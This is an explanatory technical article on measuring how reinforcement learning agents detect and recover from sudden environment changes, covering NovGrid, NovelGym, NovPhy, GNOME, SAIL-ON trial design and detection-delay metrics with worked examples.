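# Measuring how fast and how well agents adapt after their environment changes

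## What happens in a change experiment, and what is measured

A change experiment tests how an artificial agent copes when its environment stops working the way it has learned. The experimenter lets the agent practise a task until its scores level off, then changes an object or a rule without telling it and keeps recording its scores. Researchers call the change a novelty, and a trial is one run that starts in the normal environment and switches once to the changed one. The result is a series of scores from before and after the change, and measuring adaptation largely means deciding which numbers to take from each part.

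### A door and two keys

Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) ran a small example in *NovGrid*, a toolkit for introducing changes into gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares. The room has two keys and a locked door with a goal square behind it. At first one key opens the door. Partway through the run, that key stops working and only the other one opens the door. Nothing in the room looks different afterwards, so the agent can discover the change only by trying the old key and failing.

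The agent is the program that picks the actions, such as turning, stepping forward, picking up a key or trying the door. The environment is everything that responds to those actions. In NovGrid, even the agent's body counts as part of the environment, so only the decision-making belongs to the agent. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. The reward is the numerical score that the environment returns. In the standard version of this task, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, a success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) and a failure earns 0. The reward for success therefore ranges from close to 1 for a quick finish to 0.1 for a finish at the step limit.

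A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts, collects reward, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more of it. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], where H is the maximum number of steps. In the door task, every term of that sum is zero except the one for reaching the goal. Picking up the right key earns no reward, so when the agent's old key fails, it gets no signal that the other key is worth trying.

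*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes how an agent gets out of this position. The agent still takes the old key to the door, but the door stays shut. Each failure slightly lowers the value the policy assigns to standing there, because doing so no longer leads to reward. Eventually the policy favors other locations, and the agent wanders more and comes across the other key. Once the agent has opened the door with that key, it can reach the reward again and learns faster.

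The agent in the 2022 run learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. It trained on a 6×6 grid for 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes. Then the keys swapped roles and it trained for another 500,000 steps. With learning switched off, the trained policy scored 0.0531 in the changed room, where an agent acting at random scored 0. After one episode of learning, it scored 0.22. About 300,000 steps after the change, its reward levelled off at about 0.8, which Balloch and colleagues describe as lower than before.

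If the run used the standard reward, as the 2023 experiments did, any success earned at least 0.1, so an average of 0.0531 means that at least 47 attempts in 100 failed. If the successes were quick ones worth about 0.95 each, only about one attempt in eighteen succeeded. The 0.22 is harder to interpret. Balloch and colleagues call it reasonable and see some promise in it, but they do not say how many test episodes it came from, and if there were few, a handful of lucky attempts would change it a lot.

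The 2022 results were meant as a lower bound, since the agent could handle novelty only by continuing to learn. The 2023 experiments repeated the key swap on an 8×8 grid and let agents train for up to 10 million steps. Averaged over three runs, PPO scored 0.973 before the change and 0.971 after it, though it needed 2.25 million steps to get within 95% of that final level. PPO's 2022 score of 0.8 was therefore probably not the best it can do with swapped keys. A longer run might well have raised that score, but the grids differ, so the comparison is not conclusive. Balloch's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested eleven variants of exploration on the same change, introduced after 5 million steps of training.

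### Four quantities on one curve

The first measure is detection delay, the number of steps, episodes or tasks between the change and the agent's report that something has changed. It is undefined for the agent in the 2022 curve, because a plain PPO agent has no means of reporting anything. That agent still recovered much of its score, which fits Balloch's remark that adaptation does not require explicit detection. Other agents do report changes, so experimenters can measure their delay. WorldCloner, the system introduced in the 2023 paper, keeps a list of learned rules about what each action does, and one of its triggers for declaring a novelty is the same rule failing twice in a row.

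Next comes the fall. The performance drop is the agent's average score in a stated window just before the change, minus its score after the change but before it has learned anything from the new conditions. The 2022 paper supplies 0.0531 for the score after the change and no figure for the score before it. Had the agent been scoring about 0.97, as PPO did on the larger grid, the drop would have been about 0.92. (The paper's own term for the 0.0531 is "resilience", a word that other work defines differently.)

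Recovery time is the amount of interaction between the change and the moment the agent reaches a recovery target, so it depends on which target is chosen. After the keys swapped, the agent took about 300,000 steps to reach its own final level. That level was still below its score before the swap when the run ended, so the time it would need to recover its old score is unknown.

The last quantity is asymptotic performance, the level at which the score settles, usually measured as an average over the final part of the trial. Here it was about 0.8, a score that different behaviors can produce. An agent would score 0.8 if it always reached the goal, using on average 22% of the time limit, or if it reached the goal almost immediately in 82% of attempts and failed in the rest.

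Some test environments include these stages in their procedure. In the *NovelGym* (2024) protocol, the experimenter observes the agent's performance immediately after injecting the novelty, lets the agent adapt, and evaluates it again after a fixed time or once it meets a convergence criterion.

### Why one average is not enough

Ranking agents by their average reward over the whole run is simpler but can be misleading. In an invented example, two agents each practise for 100 episodes, the environment changes, and each continues for 100 more.

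| Episodes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (before the change) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 101–150 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 151–200 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average over the run | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The average score after a change doesn't show how far an agent's score fell or whether it recovered. For example, agent A's score might drop sharply and take 50 episodes to return to its old level, while agent B's score drops half as much but never recovers any of the loss. Someone choosing a controller for a machine that must not fail badly even for an hour might prefer B, while someone who expects the new conditions to last for years would want A.

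The average reward also depends on when the experimenter stops the run. If the run ends at episode 150, A averages 0.63 and B averages 0.77. If both agents continue at their final levels to episode 300, A averages 0.77 and B averages 0.63. The average also doesn't show whether or when an agent detected the change. Agent B could have reported it in the first episode after the change or not at all, and its average would still be 0.7.

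Reporting only the final level loses just as much information, as the 2023 key-change results show. After the change, PPO settled at 0.971, WorldCloner at 0.970 and DreamerV2 (an agent that learns a neural model of its environment and practises inside it) at 0.973. These differences are too small to interpret with only three runs. But DreamerV2 needed 530,000 steps to reach 95% of its final level, while WorldCloner needed 980,000 and PPO needed 2.25 million, about four times as many as DreamerV2.

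### Two neighbouring kinds of test

Change experiments are easy to confuse with tests of zero-shot generalization, in which an agent trains in one set of environments and then faces others it has never seen. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a strict definition, under which the agent gets no further training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand. In the survey's example, which uses the game collection Procgen, an agent trains on 200 generated levels of a game and the experimenter then scores it on the full range. This kind of test measures how much of what the agent already knows carries over. It gives one score per environment but no recovery time, because the agent's performance isn't expected to recover.

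A change experiment includes a zero-shot measurement. The 0.0531 came from a frozen agent, one whose learning the experimenter has switched off, so it measures how the swapped keys affect the old policy before any learning can help. Zero-shot tests leave out the rest of the curve. However, Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that takes in the whole history of an episode, instead of only the present situation, can adapt without further training. A frozen agent can still have this kind of memory, so an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of the change alone has to consider both learning and memory.

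Continual learning differs in another way: the old tasks come back. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual arrangement, in which an agent learns a sequence of tasks and, after each one, the experimenter tests it on every task so far. Write p(i, j) for the score on task j after training on tasks 1 to i. Average performance after task i is then the mean of p(i, 1), p(i, 2), …, p(i, i), and the forgetting of task i by the end of a sequence of N tasks is

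forgetting of task i = max(p(i, i) − p(N, i), 0).

In the door example, suppose an agent scores 0.97 with the original key, learns to use the other key equally well, and then scores 0.05 when the experimenter restores the original lock. Continual learning counts this drop as forgetting of 0.92. A change experiment does not penalize it because, as Balloch and colleagues put the distinction, adaptation to novelty requires good performance only on the task at hand, which is the old world before the change and the new world after it. That standard seems right when a lock has been replaced for good. It is too lenient when conditions switch back and forth, because an agent that overwrites its old policy must relearn at every switch, and a trial with a single switch cannot measure that relearning.

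Usage in the literature is looser than these definitions. Pan and colleagues note that researchers often use "lifelong" and "continual" interchangeably, although work called "lifelong" tends to emphasise fast adaptation to new tasks and work called "continual" tends to emphasise avoiding forgetting. Because the label is a poor guide to what was measured, it is safer to check which environment the agent was in for each score and whether it was still learning.

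### Where the measurements came from

Much of this way of measuring goes back to Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* announced the programme in February 2019. Ted Senator, the programme manager, gave the example of a chess game in which the board grows or rooks start to move like bishops midway through. Senator wanted systems that would recognise that the world had changed, characterise the change, adapt their response, and update their model of the world. According to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty*, the work began in November 2019 and was to continue until 2023.

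DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticises earlier tests of novelty because researchers had usually invented the novelty on which they tested their own systems. SAIL-ON therefore had some teams build generators of novel situations and others build agents, while a government team checked the results independently. The call asked for separate metrics for identifying a change and for responding to it. It made the independent variable the number of examples of the new situation, such as moves played since the aim of the chess game changed or poker hands dealt since sevens became wild. This number is the horizontal axis of the learning curve after the change. Characterising the change, the second item on Senator's list, can't be measured on this curve, because an agent can recover its score completely and still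 be unable to describe what happened.

The programme's own results support measuring detection and response separately. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes an agent that played Monopoly in trials of 100 games, with a novelty introduced during one game and kept for the rest. Without novelty, the agent won 76.5% of its games. The programme rated two classes of changes as hard. Under one, the agent's detection score was 48% and its win rate fell to 28.9%. Under the other, its detection score was only 32%, but it won 81.6% of its games, more than under the normal rules. NovGrid grew out of the same effort. DARPA funded part of the work, and its authors thank the SAIL-ON working group on metrics.

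## Test environments and the design of a trial

The simulated worlds used for change experiments range from a small room with two keys to a full game of Monopoly. They differ in what the agent can see and how many decisions it needs to reach a solution. In some, the switch changes other things besides the rule being tested.

### Switching the rules between episodes

NovGrid builds on MiniGrid, a library of small gridworlds, and changes the rules between two episodes. At the start of every episode, MiniGrid calls a reset function, which calls another function to lay out the walls, doors, keys and goal. Balloch and colleagues added a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and the original program. The experimenter gives the wrapper an episode number. The original functions run until that episode, and from then on the wrapper runs replacements for both, so every new grid follows the changed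 rules. To create a new kind of change, a researcher only has to write a new grid-laying function. Because the rules change between episodes, a key never stops working while the agent is holding it.

By default, a MiniGrid agent sees only the 7×7 block of squares in front of it. NovGrid comes with eleven ready-made changes. Some affect objects, such as moving the goal, unlocking a locked door, or making lava no longer deadly. Others affect the agent's actions. For example, it may have to issue the pick-up command twice, or it may move two squares for each forward command. Balloch and colleagues keep the number of actions and the size and shape of the observations constant, so the agent can't detect a change from the format of its inputs.

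*NovelGym* drops that restriction. It treats an environment E as a collection of parts, and an injected change as a function v that turns E into a new environment E′ in which at least one part is different. The change can affect the layout of the grid, the entities in it, the recipes for turning some items into others, the available actions, the cost of actions, or the transition dynamics, which determine what each action leads to. In the last case, there is some state s and some action a for which

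τ(s, a) ≠ τ′(s, a),

so the same action in the same situation now has a different result. Researchers can also combine several transformations into one change.

The researcher writes a short configuration file that lists the parts to override and the episode at which to override them. For example, a file that makes traders busy half the time gives an episode number, replaces the normal trade action with a modified one, and sets the proportion of refusals to 0.5. A few lines of Python implement the random refusals. A change that only rearranges existing parts, such as splitting the world into two rooms, needs no code beyond the file.

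### Building a pogo stick

NovelGym's agent has to craft a pogo stick, which takes 13 steps in the simplified version used for the experiments. The agent starts with an iron pickaxe and a tree tap (a tool for drawing rubber from trees). It breaks blocks of platinum and diamond, makes a plank and a stick, collects rubber from an oak, trades platinum for titanium, and assembles everything at a crafting table. Its main sensor, similar to a simple lidar, gives the distance to objects of each type in eight directions. The agent also observes its inventory and selected item. It has 28 actions, from single steps to compound moves such as "approach the crafting table". Two are reserved for actions that become available only after the environment changes.

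The experiments used five changes:

| Change | What is different | What the agent must do | NovelGym's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | Trees break only with an axe, which the agent now carries | Select the axe before breaking a tree | Detrimental |
| Chest | A chest holds every ingredient for the pogo stick | Nothing, though collecting from the chest saves most of the work | Beneficial |
| Trader | Trades succeed only with one empty square between agent and trader | Stand one square further away | Detrimental |
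| Fence | A fence surrounds every oak | Break the fence first | Detrimental |
| Fire | The crafting table is on fire, and there is a water bucket elsewhere | Fetch the bucket and put out the fire | Detrimental |

According to *NovelGym*, whether a change counts as a novelty depends on the agent. One type of agent in the experiments follows a plan and starts learning only when an action fails. With the chest in the room, the old plan still works, so this agent has no reason to adapt, and its entries in the results table are blank. A third label, "nuisance", is for changes that affect neither the task nor the agent's representation of the world. The labelling is loose, though, because the busy traders count as a nuisance even though they make trades fail.

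When NovelGym changes the environment, it also changes the reinforcement learner's rewards and episode limit. Before the change, the learner earns rewards for subgoals such as breaking a tree or crafting a stick. Afterwards it earns 1,000 for a finished pogo stick, loses 1 for every time step, and gets no subgoal rewards. The paper's training settings cut the maximum episode length from 1,200 steps to 400. The learner would therefore face sparser feedback and a tighter limit even if the world stayed the same. A control that changed only the rewards and the time limit would separate their effect from that of environmental changes such as the fence or the fire.

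Agents pursue the same goal in three dimensions in Polycraft, a modified version of the video game Minecraft. *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes a task that takes a plan of roughly 60 actions, counting a move of any distance as one. The agent has to break trees for wood, turn the wood into planks and sticks, build a tree tap at a workbench, place it against a standing tree, collect rubber, and return to the workbench. A change can therefore disrupt several steps at once. If some trees stop producing rubber, for instance, the agent should cut those down for wood and save the others for tapping.

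At every step, a Polycraft agent receives a 256×256-pixel image and a text file listing every object in the world, including those out of sight. Which of the two an agent uses greatly affects detection, because a new object can be in the file from the first step, while an agent relying on images has to come across it. The new object filled at least 1% of the pixels in only about one in six of the 20,988 test images that Feeney and colleagues recorded in modified worlds. Their dataset includes fences and a more productive species of tree, which affect play, and 51 kinds of inserted object that do not. Each episode is either normal or modified from beginning to end, so the recordings can test detection but not recovery.

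### Angry Birds, Monopoly and a balancing pole

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) uses a research copy of Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The agent can request a screenshot, a list of the objects' outlines and colors, or both, but it does not receive masses or friction coefficients. Its only action is to choose where to release the bird, and it can't correct the flight afterwards. It passes a task if it destroys all the pigs with the birds provided. A supplied planning tool calculates where to release the bird to hit a chosen target, but it assumes normal physics, so its calculations are wrong when gravity changes.

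Decisions in Monopoly have much less certain consequences. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, the Monopoly simulator used in SAIL-ON. The agent under test plays against three programmed opponents that do not adapt. It decides what to buy, trade, mortgage and build, and its score is the fraction of games it wins. One possible change gives the expensive Boardwalk property its own color, which lets its owner build there without also buying Park Place. A change can also vary from game to game. For example, the simulator might choose at random between three and five dice at the start of each game, so only the distribution of the number of dice stays fixed after the switch.

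Some changes make a game unusable as a test. In a public demonstration of GNOME, users could recolor all the properties except one group. When they did, the agents usually played forever, because nobody could complete a set and each player collected another $200 on every trip around the board. An experimenter has to check that a changed game still ends before counting wins.

CartPole3D requires quick reactions instead of long plans. The agent pushes a cart left, right, forwards or backwards, or leaves it alone, to keep a pole upright for 200 time steps while balls move around the arena. The agent's score is the fraction of those steps for which the pole stays up. In *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022), agents received between 37 and 73 numbers at each step, covering the positions and velocities of the cart, pole and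 balls and the positions of the walls. The changes affected, for example, the size of the balls or whether they attacked the cart.

### The SAIL-ON trial

These three environments use a trial design that Pinto, Renz and colleagues set out for any domain in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*. The agent first trains on normal tasks only. A trial then begins with more normal tasks, and the agent does not know how many. At some point the experimenter introduces a change, which stays the same in every remaining task. The agent attempts each task once, in the given order. After each task, the experimenter records the score and the agent's estimate of the probability that the world has changed. The agent also declares a threshold in advance, and an estimate above it counts as a report of change.

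Agents may learn during a trial, but the experimenter restores them to their initial state before the next one so that every trial measures the same agent. Without this reset, an agent that had experienced inverted gravity in the first trial would already know how to shoot in the second, and its average recovery time would fall with every repetition.

The switch comes at a random point because an agent could otherwise score well on detection by counting tasks. If the change always came at task 21, an agent could detect it perfectly by always reporting a change at task 21, without observing the world. Randomness makes such a rule slower or less accurate, but the rule can still detect changes. Suppose a trial begins with between 1 and 40 normal tasks, all equally likely. An agent that always reports at task 41 detects every change and never raises a false alarm, but its average delay is 20.5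 tasks (counting the one on which it reports). An agent that always reports at task 21 is right in half the trials, with an average delay of 10.5 tasks in those.

Blind counting works better when the range of possible switch points is narrower. Boult and colleagues used trials of 200 episodes with a switch after 20 to 40 normal ones. If every switch point in that range is equally likely, a report at episode 41 is always correct and comes 11 episodes into the changed world on average. A detector needs a shorter average delay than that to show that it is responding to the environment. The agents do not know the range, but their designers might, so it would be safer to keep it secret from them too. In GNOME, the number of normal games is hidden from the teams building agents and varies only within a narrow range.

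A random switch also makes trials harder to average. Boult and colleagues plotted average scores by episode number, which mixes normal and changed episodes across the range of possible switch points. The averaged curve therefore declines gradually over that range even if every agent fails as soon as the world changes. Gamage and colleagues avoid this by numbering tasks from the switch, with negative numbers for normal tasks. A smaller drawback of this method is that only the trials with the longest normal phases contribute to the far left of the curve, whereas every trial contributes a score just before the switch. Estimates of pre-change performance are therefore most reliable close to the switch.

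The software can reveal the switch to the agent even when the evaluators try to hide it. For example, a new entry in the list of actions shows that something has changed before the agent has tried anything. Kejriwal and Thomas rely partly on good faith to prevent this. Teams in the Monopoly evaluation agreed not to exploit such clues in the data format and to use only their prior model of the game and what players can observe during play. The evaluators also kept their library of about 45 to 50 changes secret, apart from small sets released from time to time to help teams improve.

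### What changes when the agent is told

Some experiments tell the agent when the environment changes, so it does not have to detect the change. *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*, DARPA SAIL-ON's documentation for image and video tests, distinguishes "given detection", in which the agent receives the identifier of the first novel item, from "system detection", in which the agent must work out where novelty begins. Gamage and colleagues call the corresponding conditions informed and uninformed.

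An informed agent has no detection delay to measure. It can start exploring or switch on a special learning method as soon as the change happens, and it can't waste effort on a false alarm. Its recovery time therefore measures only how long it takes to find a new solution, while an uninformed agent's recovery time may also include the tasks it fails before it detects the change. Even an uninformed agent has some help in a SAIL-ON trial, because Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know a trial contains one lasting change.

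The two conditions can therefore produce different recovery times for the same learning method, so comparisons that mix them need care. In the NovPhy experiments, all seven learning agents were informed, while the three agents with hand-written strategies and the random agent were not. Naive Adapt, one of the informed agents, simply shoots at pigs until it is told of the change. It then searches systematically through combinations of target, trajectory and waiting time, and repeats whichever one works. Without the announcement, it would need another way to determine when to start searching.

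### Eight changes in five physical situations

NovPhy combines each of eight changes with each of five physical scenarios, which gives 40 combinations. Depending on the scenario, the agent must destroy its target with a single force, with several forces, by rolling a round object, by making something fall, or by sliding an object that isn't round. Researchers can therefore test how an agent handles inverted gravity across all five scenarios, or rolling under all eight changes.

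The changes follow a classification drawn up by a SAIL-ON working group, with one example for each of its eight levels:

| Level | What is new or different | Example in NovPhy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | A pig or block has a new color |
| Agents | Other actors in the world | A fan blows objects from left to right |
| Actions | The behavior of other actors | An existing updraft pushes harder |
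| Interactions | How entities affect one another | Round wooden objects repel each other and attract other types |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between entities | The slingshot is on the right instead of the left |
| Environments | Conditions that apply independently of any entity | Gravity points upwards |
| Goals | The aims of other actors | The updraft becomes a downdraft |
| Events | Sequences of changes in the world | A storm begins after the first bird dies |

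Papers differ in how they name types of change, and the same name can mean different things. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists "rules" where NovPhy has "environments". In NovPhy, "actions" and "goals" refer to other actors in the world, such as the updraft, whereas an action change in NovGrid alters what the tested agent's own commands do. The Monopoly evaluation instead sorted changes into new classes of things, new attributes of existing things and new representations, such as a scrambled board. Because NovPhy has only one example per level, a low score on "environments" reflects only how an agent handled inverted gravity, and another change at that level might be far easier.

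For each combination, Gamage and colleagues designed a template for the changed task and a matching template for the normal one. A generator varies the positions of objects and adds distractions, and the testbed comes with 350 tasks per template. Each changed task must require the agent to deal with the effects of the change, and its solution must differ from the one that worked before. In the rolling scenario with inverted gravity, for example, objects roll up ramps instead of down.

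These conditions stop an agent from appearing to adapt when its old habits happen to work. Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions also make detection trivial, because an agent only has to notice that its usual solution has stopped working. They suggested separate detection trials in which the old solution still succeeds, but did not run any. NovPhy's detection scores therefore provide little evidence of whether agents can detect changes that leave their performance intact.

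Each agent faced 40 trials per combination, and each trial had 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 changed ones. Each agent therefore faced 1,600 trials and 64,000 changed tasks in total. The learning agents had first trained on normal tasks from the same template, so they had practised the situation before it changed.

The human experiment was much smaller, with 47 volunteers aged 20 to 35, none of them experienced at the game. Each volunteer played ten trials, one for each of ten combinations, which took 25 to 30 minutes in total on average. Each trial had 1 to 4 normal tasks followed by 4 changed ones. Four such sets of ten covered all 40 combinations, so if the volunteers were spread evenly, about twelve people attempted each combination.

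The human participants in NovPhy also differed from the agents in ways that the task counts do not capture. After each task, the experimenters asked them whether they had detected a novelty, which told them to look for one. People also cannot be reset between trials, so by the tenth trial a participant could have learned that something always changes within the first five tasks, even though the particular change was new. Both differences may have contributed to the participants' near-perfect detection.

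### Barriers, shortcuts and deltas

The SAIL-ON levels describe which part of the world changes, but not whether the task becomes harder. Balloch and colleagues add a classification based on the best available solutions:

- A **barrier** makes the best solutions longer. A door that needed one key now needs two.
- A **shortcut** makes them shorter on average. A door that needed a key is now unlocked.
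- A **delta** leaves them the same length but changes what they consist of. A door that needed one key now needs a different one.

The frozen agent scored almost nothing after the key swap, even though the swap was a delta. The category describes the best solution in the new world, which may be very different from the agent's old policy. A shortcut can also lower the score at first. If the agent now moves two squares per command, the goal is fewer steps away, but a policy trained on single steps may overshoot. If a door is unlocked instead, the old policy still works, and the agent may keep fetching a key it no longer needs. Its score then shows no drop or recovery, even though there was a shorter solution to learn.

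Other work uses similar categories but defines them differently. NovelGym classifies a change as "detrimental" or "beneficial" by its effect on a particular agent's ability to do the task. Its trader change is detrimental because trades fail at the usual distance, but the best solution probably changes by a step or so at most, which makes it close to a delta. Pinto and colleagues call a change a bonus, a hazard or neutral depending on whether the best agents can score higher than, lower than or about the same as a baseline agent does in the normal world.

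SAIL-ON also graded changes as easy, medium or hard. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) says the grades refer to accommodation, meaning how hard it is to perform well under the change. Boult and colleagues describe their grades differently, saying that smaller differences from the normal world are harder to detect. Their own results fit the accommodation reading better. When the balls' behavior changed, their agent took an average of 15.27 episodes to detect the easy versions and 4.03 to detect the hard ones, but it scored 0.63 on the easy versions and 0.32 on the hard ones. The hard changes were probably easier to detect because they disrupted the agent's performance more.

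### Changes that the designs leave out

Balloch and colleagues keep the mission and the reward for completing it constant in NovGrid, because they regard changed goals as closer to continual learning and multitask learning, and they leave the combination to future work. NovPhy's "goals" level changes the aim of the updraft, but the player still has to destroy the pigs. Results from NovGrid and NovPhy therefore can't show how quickly an agent would switch to a new objective, as it would have to in DARPA's example of chess with a new aim.

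NovGrid also does not distinguish between a change to one object and a change to every object of its kind. If one door stops accepting its key, the agent should keep using keys on other doors, but if all doors do, it should stop using keys on any of them. In a room with a single door, an experimenter can't tell which of these an agent has learned.

The change in a SAIL-ON trial happens all at once, so the trial does not cover a machine that wears out gradually. Every NovPhy trial contains a change, after at most 40 normal tasks. A detector that raises a false alarm once in every 500 normal tasks would look almost faultless in such trials, but in a system that ran for months without a change, all of its reports would be wrong.

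## Detection delay and false alarms

An agent can fail at detection by reporting a change before it happens or by never reporting it. If it avoids both mistakes, its delay is the number of tasks that pass between the change and its report. SAIL-ON measures early reports, correct reports and delay separately, and any one of these measures alone can rank a poor detector above a good one.

### The SAIL-ON measures

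The calculation starts with three counts from each trial:

- **FP** (false positives): normal tasks on which the agent reports a change
- **TP** (true positives): changed tasks on which it reports a change
- **FN** (false negatives): changed tasks on which it reports nothing

A correctly detected trial has FP = 0 and TP ≥ 1. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* builds three measures from these counts:

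percentage of correctly detected trials = 100 × (correctly detected trials ÷ all trials)

percentage of trials with a false alarm = 100 × (trials with FP > 0 ÷ all trials)

average missed instances = (sum of FN over correctly detected trials) ÷ (number of correctly detected trials)

The last measure is undefined if the agent correctly detected the change in none of the trials, and the documentation records it as "N/A". The documentation's formula counts a trial as correct if the agent reports a change after it happens. Gamage and colleagues state the other condition, that the agent made no report before the change.

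The percentages of correct trials and false alarms need not add up to 100, because in some trials the agent raises no alarm. An agent with 40% correct trials might have raised false alarms in the other 60% or no alarms in them, and these faults need opposite fixes.

The number of missed instances (FN) equals the detection delay only if the agent keeps reporting the change after it first detects it. Suppose an agent reports a change on the third changed task, withdraws the report for the next five tasks, and then reports the change on every later task. Its detection delay is two tasks, but FN is 7 because the five tasks without a report also count as misses.

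In NovPhy, Gamage and colleagues count the changed tasks up to and including the one on which the agent first reports a change, so an immediate report gives a delay of 1. SAIL-ON counts missed instances, so the same report gives 0. A NovPhy delay is therefore one task longer than a SAIL-ON delay for the same behavior, which matters when good detectors' delays differ by less than a task.

Unlike SAIL-ON's documentation, a function in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.metrics* counts the detecting item, as NovPhy does. The function finds the first changed item at which the agent's probability of novelty reaches a threshold. If there is none, it returns the first position, so an agent that never reports a change gets a 1, the best possible score. Anyone who uses the function has to first remove the trials in which the agent reported no change.

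### Five trials by hand

In this invented example, an agent goes through five trials, each with normal tasks followed by 40 changed ones. Once it reports a change, it does not retract the report.

| Trial | Normal tasks | First report | Outcome | Missed tasks | Delay as NovPhy counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Task 21 | Correct | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | Task 14 | Correct | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | Task 12 | False alarm | – | – |
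| 4 | 15 | None | Silent | 40 | – |
| 5 | 25 | Task 34 | Correct | 8 | 9 |

Three of the five trials are correct (60%), one has a false alarm (20%), and one has no detection (20%). The average number of missed instances is (0 + 3 + 8) ÷ 3, or about 3.7. NovPhy's delay is (1 + 4 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 4.7.

Neither average includes trial 4, in which the agent worked through 40 changed tasks without reporting anything. Adding that trial raises the average number of missed tasks to 51 ÷ 4, or 12.75. This is a minimum, because the agent might have missed many more tasks if the trial had continued.

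Suppose a second agent reports the change immediately in trial 1 and reports nothing in the other four trials. It gets a perfect score, with no false alarms and an average of 0 missed instances. Its average delay is lower than the first agent's, even though it noticed only one change and the first agent noticed three, because the average covers only the trial in which it noticed the change.

### Short delays from rare detections

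In the NovPhy results for inverted gravity, Pig Shooter, which always aims straight at a pig, had an average detection delay of 2.50 tasks. Datalab, which chooses among six strategies, had an average delay of 4.75. But Pig Shooter correctly detected the change in only 1% of its 200 trials, compared with 44% of 200 for Datalab, so Pig Shooter's average comes from about two trials and Datalab's from about 88.

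The agents' detectors monitored the pass rate for shifts. Gamage and colleagues explain that Pig Shooter's single strategy usually gives the same result throughout a trial, so its detector has few shifts to detect. The same pattern appears when the slingshot moves to the other side. The agent that shoots at random had a delay of 4.00 tasks with 1% of trials correct, and Eagle's Wing, another strategy-based agent, had a delay of 7.49 tasks with 28% of trials correct.

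The percentage of correct trials can also be misleading. When round wooden objects became magnetic, the random agent was correct in 55% of trials, more than any of the three agents with hand-written strategies. Its average delay was 18.40 tasks, close to the 20.5 expected from reporting at a random point among 40 changed tasks. Gamage and colleagues attribute this agent's reports to the randomness of its play.

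For NovPhy, Gamage and colleagues report no separate percentage for false alarms, so it is unclear how many of the 56% of trials Datalab got wrong were false alarms and how many were missed changes. They also tried twelve versions of the detector for each agent and reported the one with the most correct trials, which probably makes the percentages somewhat optimistic. This selection did not consider how quickly each version detected the change.

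Human players did far better, with 96% of trials correct and an average delay of 1.07 tasks across all the changes. Their trials had only four changed tasks, so no human delay could exceed 4, while an agent's could reach 40. This cap makes little difference, because the human average would be only about 2.6 even if the remaining 4% of trials had all ended in a correct report on a fortieth changed task. Counting tasks without looking for a change doesn't explain the result either, since always reporting a change on task 5 would give an average delay of 2.5 if every number of normal tasks was equally likely.

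Boult and colleagues distort the average in another way. In their CartPole3D results, they enter a delay of 0.0 where the agent detected nothing. For changes in how the balls interact, their detector was correct in 1% of trials and the average delay was 1.70 episodes. For changes to the balls themselves, it was correct in every trial and the average delay was 3.76 episodes. Judged by delay alone, the agent would seem faster at detecting the changes it almost always missed.

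In the medium-difficulty interaction trials, the agent detected the change in 3% of 30 trials, which means one trial, and the table gives a delay of 5.10 episodes. A single trial can't have a fractional delay. But 5.10 × 30 is 153, so the detection probably took 153 episodes, and that number was divided by all 30 trials instead of by one.

This also affects Boult and colleagues' comparison of their main detector with a version that assumed bell-shaped (Gaussian) data. For changes to the balls themselves, the Gaussian version had an average delay of 2.67 episodes, against 3.76 for the main version, but it raised false alarms in 28% of trials and the main version raised none. If this average also counted trials with false alarms as zeros, the Gaussian version's total delay was 240 episodes over 65 correct trials, or about 3.7 each, which removes nearly all of its apparent speed advantage.

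### When the clock starts

The delays so far are measured from when the experimenter makes the change, but the agent may not encounter any evidence of it until later. In the room with two keys, suppose the keys swap roles at the start of an episode, the old key first fails on step 13, and the agent reports a change on step 14. The delay is 14 steps measured from the start of the episode, but only one step measured from the first failure.

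Detection delay should be measured from the change itself if the goal is to find out how long a machine acts on outdated knowledge. For comparing detectors, it may be better to measure from the first evidence of the change, since otherwise an agent that walks to the door by a longer route would seem to have a slower detector.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, chose the first evidence. Their average delay error is

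average delay error = mean over episodes of (step of the report − first step at which the change is observable).

DreamerV2 agents were trained in normal versions of MiniGrid, four Atari games and four simulated control tasks. They then ran for 300 recorded episodes in each changed version without further learning. Every detection method ran on the same recordings, and false alarms were measured separately in the unchanged environments.

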